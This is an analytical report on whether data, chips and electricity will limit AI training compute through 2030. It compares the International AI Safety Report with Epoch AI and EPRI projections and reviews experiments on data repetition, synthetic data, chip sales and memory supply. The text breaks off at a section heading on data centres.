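# Will data, chips and energy limit AI scaling through 2030?

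## The 2025 report's answer and the projections behind it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 2e25 FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. A developer uses this compute in a training run, a continuous computation that runs on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The first and usually largest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text or other data.

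Developers keep enlarging these runs because larger runs have produced better models. A model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. This pattern has held across million-fold and even billion-fold increases in compute. It has been observed but not proven, and a lower prediction error does not translate directly into a more useful product.

The 2022 Chinchilla study found that extra compute improves a model most when the model and its training data grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. (A token is about three quarters of an English word; a parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model.) Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a run with 100 times the compute needs a model ten times the size and ten times the data. It also needs more money, electricity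 and chips, including chips that could otherwise be used for inference, which means running finished models for users.

### What the report concluded

Section 1.3 of the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) considers how long this growth could last. The report, written for governments by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on advanced AI. It estimates that the training compute of leading models grew about fourfold a year over the previous decade. A dollar bought only about 1.35 times as much computing each year as the year before, so most of the growth came from companies buying more chips.

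If fourfold annual growth continued, training runs would use about 100 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2026 (2e27 FLOP) and about 10,000 times by 2030 (2e29 FLOP). The experts called this "likely feasible" but "not guaranteed", and said it depended on investment and policy. They thought the pace was more likely to become infeasible after the 2020s, when data, chip production, capital or local electricity might run short. They left open how much the extra compute would improve capabilities and whether the returns would cover the cost.

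The *International AI Safety Report* bases its claim of feasibility mainly on one analysis, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024). Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

### How Epoch AI's model works

For electricity, chips and data, Epoch AI estimated how much will exist in 2030, what share one well-placed developer could put into a single training run, and how many FLOP that share would allow. It added a fourth limit, latency, which comes from the speed of the machines and would remain even if every supply were unlimited. Many of the inputs are educated guesses, so the researchers gave each a low, a middle and a high value and ran a simulation that drew from those ranges. The simulation linked some inputs. For instance, fast growth in chip output tends to go with fast growth in power for data centres.

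| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | What sets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2e28 to 2e30 | 1,000 to 100,000 | Power that one developer can gather across US data centres |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | 5,000 to 250,000 | Output of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,000 to 10 million | Stock of usable text, images and video |
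| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | 150,000 to 5 million | Steps that chips must perform one after another |
| Overall | about 2e29 | 10,000 | Electricity first, then chips |

The overall figure almost exactly matches the fourfold trend. But the ranges for electricity, chips and data all begin below 2e29, and at the low end of the electricity range, the largest possible run would be a tenth the size of the projected one. These projections therefore support "likely", but not a much stronger claim.

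**Electricity.** Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model of 4e25 FLOP, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With its share of servers, networking and cooling, each chip accounts for 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A 2e29 run is 5,000 times larger. Its power demand grows much less than that, because Epoch AI expected three changes by 2030:

- chips that do four times as much work per watt;
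- a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the work per watt again;
- runs that last three times as long.

Together, these factors multiply to make the run 24 times more power-efficient. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives a little over 200, and multiplying that by 27 megawatts gives just under 6 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The longer schedule lowers peak power by spreading the same work over more days, but it doesn't save energy.

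US data centres had about 40 GW of power capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company might hold a third of this and devote 80% of its share to one training run, or about 8 GW. Allowing for uncertainty, the range is 2 to 45 GW. These figures assume that the run is spread over several sites linked by fibre-optic cable. A single campus could supply 1 to 5 GW. The analysis is conservative about supply because it assumes growth no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast, and excludes any crash programme to build power stations.

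**Chips.** A 2e29 FLOP training run would need AI chips with the combined computing power of almost 20 million H100s. If one developer can obtain about a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must equal around 100 million H100s. Nvidia was forecast to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

Silicon wafers are not the main obstacle, since 2 million H100s would take up only about 5% of the relevant production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes them. The tighter limits are high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that sits beside the processor and comes from a few firms, and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one chip. From the expansion plans for both, Epoch AI projected that output would grow by 30% to 100% a year. In its median case a single developer could put 100 million H100-equivalents into one run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. (The figure of 100 million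 thus turns up twice with different meanings. It is the worldwide total that the on-trend run requires, and also the amount that median supply would give to one developer.)

The range for data is the widest of all, because it depends on how far pictures and video can substitute for text. Latency limits scaling because training proceeds in batches, and each batch must pass through every layer of the model and back before the next can begin. Larger models have more layers, and chips need a minimum time to exchange results at each one, so a run of a few months has room for only a limited number of steps. Making batches bigger helps very little beyond a certain size. Epoch AI estimates that the latency limit is at least 15 times above the 2030 trend.

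### The report against its source

The *International AI Safety Report* says the largest training runs in 2030 will need 1–5 GW. In Epoch AI's analysis, that range is what a single campus could supply, and the run itself needs about 6 GW. The difference matters little at 5 GW, which would support a 2e29 FLOP run lasting more than 300 days, but 1 GW would support only about 1e28 FLOP, a twentieth of the projected run. The report's range may have come from a different calculation. Epoch AI later estimated that power for frontier training has historically grown 2.2 times a year, and 27 megawatts growing at that rate for six years gives about 3 GW, which is within the range. However, the report shows no calculation, and the source it relies on for feasibility gives the higher figure of 6 GW.

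Two smaller discrepancies don't change the verdict. The *International AI Safety Report* is more optimistic than Epoch AI about chip production, which it estimates could support training runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, whereas Epoch AI's median of 9e29 FLOP is about 45,000 times. The report is more pessimistic than Epoch AI about latency. It also draws on a second estimate and places the latency limit between 10,000 and 10 million times GPT-4, and the low end of that range is the size of the run projected for 2030.

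The lack of a funding forecast is a more serious gap. Epoch AI estimated that the cluster for a 2e29 run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but said that whether anyone would pay for it was outside its scope. It briefly argued that because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, AI that could replace even a fraction of that labour would justify trillions in investment. It did not estimate how much capital developers could raise by a given year. The *International AI Safety Report* lists financial capital among the bottlenecks that may limit scaling after the 2020s, but the 2024 model does not estimate when that would happen. "Likely feasible" therefore means that the physical inputs could probably be found.

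### What later projections changed

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and which appeared in September 2025, kept the main conclusion of the institute's earlier analysis. Training compute would continue to grow four to five times a year, and the largest models of 2030 would take about 1e29 FLOP, 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of the report. These two figures agree only roughly, since 1,000 times the compute of Grok 3, which xAI had released that February, would be 4e29 FLOP. The estimated power for such a training run rose to about 10 GW, and the cluster would cost about $200 billion. Investment, a marginal concern in the earlier analysis, was now the largest uncertainty over whether compute would keep growing.

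A month earlier, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) had given the power question fuller treatment. EPRI is a US research institute for the electricity industry, and it wrote the paper with Epoch AI. Their forecast rests on one relation:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

The projections assume that each year compute grows 4.2-fold, efficiency improves by 33% to 52%, and training runs lengthen by 10% to 20%. Power demand then grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year from around 100 megawatts in early 2025, and the largest training run of 2030 draws 4 to 16 gigawatts.

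The lower end is close to the 2024 calculation. The upper end applies if 8-bit arithmetic brings no gain and training runs barely lengthen. The second condition is quite plausible, because developers dislike long runs. A competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can finish at the same time with a better model. EPRI cites earlier work that puts the sensible maximum at 14 to 15 months, and Epoch AI noted reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. The 2024 figure of 6 GW rises to 17 GW without the assumption that runs triple in length.

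EPRI acknowledges that developers short of power might instead accept slower growth in compute. Its forecast covers demand and does not model the limits on supply. The paper leaves open whether 10 GW training runs will be feasible by 2030, even across several sites.

The next edition of the safety report, published in February 2026, replaced 1–5 GW with 4–16 GW. It also revised the growth in training compute, but it gives two figures that look incompatible. In the summary, training compute grows 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. In the main text, it grows fivefold a year, leading to models with roughly 3,000 times the compute of today's. Fivefold annual growth gives a 125-fold increase in three years and a 3,125-fold increase in five. The end of 2025 to the end of 2030 is five years, so the larger figure continues the trend. The smaller figure fits only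 if the count starts around the end of 2027 or growth stops about two years early, and the report does not specify which.

The choice of multiple greatly changes the resulting FLOP. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP (a quarter of the 2e27 projected for the end of 2026). A 125-fold increase from there gives about 6e28, less than a third of the 2e29 considered likely feasible under the 2024 model. A 3,000-fold increase gives 1.5e30, which exceeds that model's median for chips and is near the top of its range for electricity. The "likely feasible" verdict applied to 2e29, so it does not cover a run seven times larger.

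On its trends page, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI still gives fivefold annual growth since 2020 and expects the trends to continue through 2030. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they will not, because bigger clusters take longer to build. xAI finished its Colossus cluster of more than 100,000 H100s in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical, and Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 GW, has a lead time of four to five years. If each generation takes longer than the last, annual growth falls even when money and electricity are available.

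The share of the world's AI chips that one training run can use also limits scaling. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the world's installed AI computing power was growing 2.3 times a year, about half as fast as training runs, so runs can outpace the total only by using a larger share of it. A run's share was then about 2.5%, and the 2024 model's central value for the maximum is 26%. At fourfold to fivefold growth a year, a run would reach that maximum in three to four years, in 2028 or 2029. After that, runs could grow only about as fast as the chip stock. A developer that keeps gaining on its rivals could delay this somewhat. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

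### How far extrapolation reaches

Extending a trend line is a reasonable way to forecast over a few years. Epoch AI notes that extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the size of 2024's largest training run fairly accurately. Training compute also kept growing through changes that might have stopped it. Language models displaced image recognition at the frontier, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about two thirds a year.

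The projection's weakness is that its error bars come from the same history. EPRI's interval for compute growth, 3.6 to 4.9 times a year, measures how steady past growth was and doesn't account for changes in what developers want or can afford. On this path, power demand and hardware costs roughly double each year, or grow about a thousandfold every decade. The paper therefore describes a slowdown as a matter of "when, not if", and as almost certain by the 2030s.

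Supply ceilings can rule out a training run, but a run that is physically possible may not happen, because a developer may find a better use for the same chips.

These projections are also not independent. Two members of the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report*, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, worked at Epoch AI. Epoch AI co-wrote the electricity forecast, and the February 2026 edition of the report cites Epoch AI for the growth rate of compute and the feasibility of continuing that growth. Much of the agreement between these documents comes from shared data and some shared authors.

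## What training experiments show about running out of data

Data is the easiest of the four limits to test, because researchers can give a small model too little data and measure how much worse it performs. These experiments provide evidence that doesn't depend on Epoch AI's projections.

### How much data a run needs

At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula for training compute depends on the number of tokens alone:

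largest run in FLOP = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The largest known training datasets of 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of 7e25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, enough for 8e28 FLOP. Developers would have only 100 trillion tokens if they were limited to ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, and 3,000 trillion if they could use private data. By the same calculation, the 2e29 FLOP run projected for 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens, so one pass over the web's text would not be enough.

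Images and video could make up the difference. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which add about 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. The figure of 22 is a guess within a range of 2 to 290, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph of text. Much of the data on the web is also too low in quality to train on. In Epoch AI's central case, filtering leaves a fifth of the data, and training on that fifth five times offsets the loss. At the high end, 6 quadrillion tokens of text and imagery double by 2030, filters remove 80%, and the model trains on the rest ten times. The full range is 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens. Because training compute rises with the square of the data, this fiftyfold range corresponds to training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP.

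The formula also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. These sparse models learn more from the same compute but seem to need more data. The 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028*, citing measurements from that January, puts the best number of tokens per active parameter at three times that of a dense model when one parameter in eight is active, and six times when one in 32 is. Epoch AI mentioned in a footnote that sparsity might lower the data ceiling by a factor of ten or more, but left it out of the estimate because researchers understood it poorly.

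Applied to a 2e29 run, these ratios give:

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed | Passes over 500 trillion tokens | Passes over the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (all parameters active) | 20 | 820 trillion | 1.6 | 8 |
| Sparse, 1 in 8 active | 60 | 1,400 trillion | 3 | 14 |
| Sparse, 1 in 32 active | 120 | 2,000 trillion | 4 | 20 |

A developer short of data could instead build a larger model than the 20-token rule recommends and accept a smaller gain from each FLOP. Otherwise, a lot depends on how many times the developer can usefully train a model on the same text.

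### Reading the same text again

In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over a dataset were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. Their formula, as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) sets it out, makes each pass worth a fixed fraction of the one before:

effective tokens = unique tokens × (1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + …)

Here δ is the share of its value that the data loses with each pass. Under this formula another pass always helps a little.

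Repeating data too many times can make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text and let compute grow freely. With ordinary settings, too many passes made models worse at predicting new text because they were memorising the training text. Increasing model size eventually hurt too, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff's group had also seen runs get worse in this way, but left most of them out when fitting the formula.

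The main remedy was weight decay, a standard setting that pulls parameters toward zero during training and so discourages memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, error again fell steadily as models grew, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it further. Kim and colleagues estimate that, in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large models, the combined method needs 5.17 times less data than the ordinary one. The best system they trained, an average of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, matched the ordinary method trained on 3.75 times as much data. The ordinary method already included repeated passes over the data, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

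In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second remedy, hiding random words while the model learns to predict the next one. In models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters that already had strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data, but it required processing each batch twice. They also found that the Chinchilla formula fits badly when data is scarce. The formula implies that a shortage hurts small and large models equally, but in their runs it hurt the larger models more.

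Results depend heavily on the baseline. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reported that diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden words, outperformed ordinary next-word models. Xu and colleagues reproduced that gap with the usual weight decay, but it disappeared when they used stronger weight decay for both kinds of model.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of the value of repeated data. Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared each with runs on fresh text. Tokens in a second pass kept 87% to 102% of the value of fresh ones. At 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. These findings fit the 2023 result better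 than they seem to, because even fresh tokens reduce error only slightly late in training, so losing half their value has little effect on the final error.

Given these numbers, Epoch AI's central case looks somewhat generous, because it counts five passes over 100 trillion good tokens as 500 trillion tokens. If each repeated token is worth half a new one, the total is 300 trillion, and the ceiling from text alone falls from 8e28 FLOP to about 3e28. A dense 2e29 FLOP run on those 100 trillion tokens would have about 2.4 unique tokens per parameter and need eight passes. Chai and Xiong trained a separate set of models at almost the same ratio, 2.5, and those models' error on web text was lowest after about four passes.

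That comparison extrapolates from models of at most 1.2 billion parameters to one of 40 trillion, and it may be too pessimistic for three reasons. Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay. Training on images and video as well would reduce the number of passes needed. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), a mathematical analysis of a much simpler kind of model with some checks on language models, concludes that larger datasets can be repeated more times while remaining nearly as useful as new data.

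Sparse models may tolerate repetition worse than dense ones, which would be a problem because they also need more data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared dense and sparse models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. Repetition began to hurt dense models slightly at eight passes over the data and sparse ones at four, and by 32 passes the sparse models had lost their advantage. The damage tracked total parameters, since parameters that are idle for some text can still memorise other text when the router selects them. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, let sparse models beat dense ones even beyond 64 passes, though they never matched models trained on fresh data. Weight decay made no clear difference, but Jha and colleagues tried values only up to 0.4, and the best values in Kim and colleagues' experiments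 ranged from 0.8 to 3.2.

*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports the opposite. In models with up to 1.92 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes over the data, sparse training delayed the point where repetition stopped helping. With a fixed amount of data, the best results came at about 50% sparsity, which is far less sparse than a model with one active parameter in 32. It is therefore unsettled whether heavy sparsity makes repetition less useful.

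### Model collapse

Developers can also have models write new training text, known as synthetic data. The best-known objection is model collapse. In a 2024 paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that rare material disappeared first. A model's output contains fewer unusual sentences than the text it learned from, so each model in the series learns from a narrower sample and more is lost. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a 124-million-parameter model in which a dataset with as little as 1% synthetic text could cause collapse.

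Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse depends on synthetic text replacing human text. If developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it, later models can still learn the rare cases. *Will we run out of data?* (2022, since revised) also lists mixing as a remedy, though only a partial one. Kim and colleagues object that Gerstgrasser's comparisons didn't hold compute or data equal, but their own experiment supports his group's conclusion. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, had it generate text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on that text mixed with the original tokens. The second model performed better, even though the generated text couldn't have contained knowledge from outside those 200 million tokens.

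This was one round of training, but collapse is predicted to happen over many rounds. The web is also slowly filling with model output that developers didn't choose to add.

### Rewriting the web

Most synthetic pre-training text is now a rewrite of existing pages. Kang and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison, with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters and datasets of up to 200 billion tokens. They tested web pages that a model had rephrased, and "textbooks" that a model had written from keywords.

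Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. A mix of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone at larger data budgets, and the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Training on generated textbooks alone did notably worse than training on web text, which Kang and colleagues consider consistent with model collapse. An 8-billion-parameter generator produced better training text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter generator brought no further gain.

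The speed-up is impressive, but it doesn't directly measure how much a developer short of data would gain, because these models had plenty of fresh web text available. The baseline was also unfiltered Common Crawl, so part of the benefit may come from cleaning up bad pages. A developer who already filters heavily might gain less.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) limited a 300-million-parameter model to 200 million real tokens and had a larger model rephrase every document up to 32 times. The rephrasing helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real data, but the benefit was levelling off. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting explanations between the parts of a document raised it to 1.80.

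Yu and Xiong (2026) report larger gains in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They limited models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters to a tenth of their compute-optimal data, and used a small generator to rephrase each document or turn it into questions, comparisons and worked reasoning. Whenever training stalled, they retrained the generator to favour text that the model had not yet learned. This method was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as plain repetition. At 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, it also beat training on an equal quantity of unique human text.

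That last result is less surprising given that it was an average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests, and some of the synthetic text was in question-and-answer form. At 2 billion parameters, the synthetic method scored 5.6 percentage points higher on CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, but 2.6 points lower on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. Kim and colleagues measured error on ordinary web text, a stricter test of whether synthetic data can replace it, and found much smaller gains.

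### Answers that can be checked, and answers that can't

In mathematics and programming, developers can produce training data that goes beyond what people have written. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one (by running the code against tests, for instance), and developers train on the successes. This works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The check also removes errors that would otherwise build up from one model to the next.

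The price is compute. Epoch AI considered a model with N parameters that writes data for a successor trained with ten times the compute:

- The successor has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters, so training it costs 6 × 3.2 × N, or 19N FLOP per token.
- Writing a token normally costs 2N FLOP. To match the quality the successor needs, the older model must reason step by step, at about ten times the cost, or 20N.

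Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, which doubles the total. If compute grows fourfold a year, that delays a developer by six months. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative, and it leaves out rejected attempts. If only one attempt in five passes the check, generating the data takes five times as much compute.

There was also some doubt in 2025 about how much this kind of training teaches models. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment in which trained models solved more problems than the original models on the first try, but fewer when both had many tries. The original models overtook them at between 8 and 400 tries, depending on the test. Training seemed to make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. But the training runs lasted only 150 to 450 steps, so they are weak evidence about longer training or newer models.

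The *International AI Safety Report* said in January 2025 that synthetic data worked in fields where answers can be formally checked, but that it was unclear whether it would work elsewhere. The 2026 edition still described this as uncertain, and named creative writing, strategic planning and scientific hypotheses as areas where errors could compound.

Synthetic versions of general web text helped in all three rewriting studies, even though such text has no answer key. One reason is that a rewrite can be checked against its source document. Yu and Xiong rewarded their generator for staying faithful to the source. After this training, 96% of its reformatted texts were faithful, up from 35%. When they removed the faithfulness reward at 400 million parameters, the gain over repetition fell from 5.2 times to 2.1 times.

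But faithful rewriting only helps a model learn what people have already written. The textbooks in Kang and colleagues' study, which weren't based on source documents, did worst. The 2025 doubt still applies to synthetic text meant to contain something new in a field where claims can't easily be checked.

### From small models to the largest runs

A dense 2e29 FLOP run would train a model with about 40 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. Kang and colleagues' largest model had 3 billion parameters, about 14,000 times fewer, and their largest dataset was 4,000 times smaller. The repetition experiments mostly used 2 billion unique tokens or fewer.

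Small experiments can refute general claims. One student model that beats its teacher is enough to show that synthetic data needn't cause collapse, and a few dozen overfitted models show that repeating data can do harm. Small experiments are much less reliable for numbers such as "four passes" or "30% synthetic", because results change with model size, and not always in the same direction. The benefit of hiding words grew with model size in Xu and colleagues' runs, while Kang and colleagues' projections favoured rephrased text less as models grew. In Chai and Xiong's runs, with data fixed at one billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about 4 for one of 2 billion. This is discouraging for developers whose models grow faster than the web.

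Another problem is that the gain in the megadocs experiment may not fully carry over to the world's largest model, because its developer would have no larger model to generate the text. In the experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote training text for a student model less than a twentieth of its size, and it had learned from far more than the student's 200 million tokens. Some of the measured gain may be knowledge passed down from the larger model, although Kim and colleagues argue from further tests that this isn't the whole explanation.

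Developers have already used synthetic text to train much larger models than these. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, a model that the US company Arcee trained on 17 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrased web text. Developers can therefore produce trillions of synthetic tokens, though 8 trillion is only about 1% of what a 2e29 FLOP run needs. Measuring how much the synthetic text helped would take a second, equally expensive run on human text alone.

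## What chip sales and power supply show so far

Electricity and chips are the two lowest limits on AI scaling in the 2024 model. We now have more than two years of chip sales and construction since then, which is enough to check the assumptions behind both limits.

### Chip sales against the projection

The 2024 model assumed that each year manufacturers would make 30% to 100% more AI chips and the chips would get 44% faster. At those rates, the total computing power sold would multiply by 1.9 to 2.9 each year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the actual figure since 2024 is about 2.5, in the upper half of that range. If chips did get 44% faster each year, manufacturers must have sold about 74% more of them each year.

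Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, when Nvidia's H100 arrived soon after ChatGPT. It may now be slowing further, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of July 2026. But shipments of Google's chips, which Broadcom supplies, doubled from the previous quarter to the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

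A training run can use chips from earlier years, so the total stock matters more than one year's sales. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The 2e29 FLOP run projected for 2030 needs a worldwide stock of about 100 million, if one developer can use a fifth of it. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in autumn 2027. Even at 50% a year, it would reach that level by the end of 2029. A chip shortage is therefore unlikely to prevent a run of that size.

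The 1.5e30 FLOP training run that fivefold annual growth implies is much harder. It needs a chip stock of about 750 million. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 790 million by the end of 2029, only about 5% more than needed.

### How the sales figures are made

Chip companies rarely say how many chips they sell, so these totals are estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the steps for Nvidia:

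1. Take Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products, which it publishes every quarter ($111 billion for February to October 2025).
2. Split the revenue between chip models, mostly using what the company tells investors.
3. Divide each part by an estimated price. For the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems, the range is $33,000 to $42,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped, outside China, 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell. The method gives 4.3 million for Hopper and 2.54 million for Blackwell. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, perhaps because the method assigns too much revenue to Hopper or assumes too high a price for Blackwell.

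Chip sales are easiest to estimate for Nvidia. The estimates for Google rest on Broadcom's statements to investors and a model of what the chips cost to make, and there is even less evidence for Amazon. In most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The database converts each chip to H100s by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100s, but actual speeds can differ from the rated ones.

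Growth rates are more reliable than totals, because an error that is the same every year cancels out. However, the Nvidia check found an error that changes between chip generations, which does not cancel out. The database also counts chips when they are ready to install, which can be months before they run in a data centre.

### Which manufacturing step limits output

TSMC makes the advanced wafers for AI chips and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded packaging capacity, memory became the main limit. In the second half of 2025, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, even though US export controls had shut Chinese buyers out of the market. All three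 memory makers are effectively sold out, and the shortage is forecast to last through 2027.

Memory is also the largest part of a chip's cost. High-bandwidth memory costs roughly $10 to $20 per gigabyte. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200 of 2024, so its memory costs around $3,000 to $6,000. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon.

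Packaging is still scarce. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described capacity as "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026), though the company is expanding it quickly. In the table below, the figures up to 2025 are analysts' estimates that Epoch AI collected. The later figures are plans from the trade press. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) gives those for 2026 and 2028, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports the 2027 figure as market talk.

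| Year | TSMC packaging capacity (wafers a month) | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| End of 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | about 160% |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | about 90% |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 (expected) | about 90% |
| 2027 | 200,000 (reported) | about 55% |
| 2028 | 260,000 (planned) | 30% |

Growth has been near or above the top of the 2024 model's range of 30% to 100%, but on these plans it falls to the bottom of that range by 2028. The later dates are approximate, so the last two percentages are rough. Wafers are also an imperfect measure of chips, because newer chips take up more of each wafer and do more work. According to HardverFokusz's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), a Hungarian trade report, larger chips with more memory also slow down the packaging machines, a new plant takes three years to reach full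 output, and packaging prices may rise by up to 20%.

Advanced wafers may be the next bottleneck. AI chips used only about 12% of them in 2025, so chip designers could get more by outbidding phone makers. Getting more becomes harder as Nvidia's Rubin moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that this process was already short of capacity by September 2026. TSMC's new 3-nanometre plants are due to start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028. A plant takes two to three years to build, and TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* forecasts that supply will stay tight for three years.

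The evidence therefore best supports memory as the main limit on AI chip production in 2026, with packaging and advanced wafers close behind. Extra memory alone might not raise output much, because packaging or wafers would soon run short. Making more memory or wafers eventually takes more lithography machines, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* page doesn't list these machines among the three main bottlenecks.

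The strongest argument that chips will limit training before 2030 is that training runs are growing faster than the chip stock and will reach their largest plausible share of it in 2028 or 2029. After that, training compute can keep growing as fast only if chip production speeds up, which TSMC doesn't expect. In January 2026 the company forecast that AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If that means 57% more chips a year, and chip performance improves 44% a year, the computing power sold would grow about 2.3-fold a year. The stock would reach roughly 530 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, well short of the 750 million needed for a 1.5e30 FLOP run. Epoch AI argues that a faster build-out would take "dramatic economic changes", since AI capital expenditure is already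 approaching $1 trillion a year.

This is a good argument that growth will slow towards the end of the decade, but not that it will stop. Memory was scarce throughout 2025, yet the amount of computing power sold more than doubled. Sales records can't show how much faster sales would have grown if memory had been plentiful.

### The largest data centres

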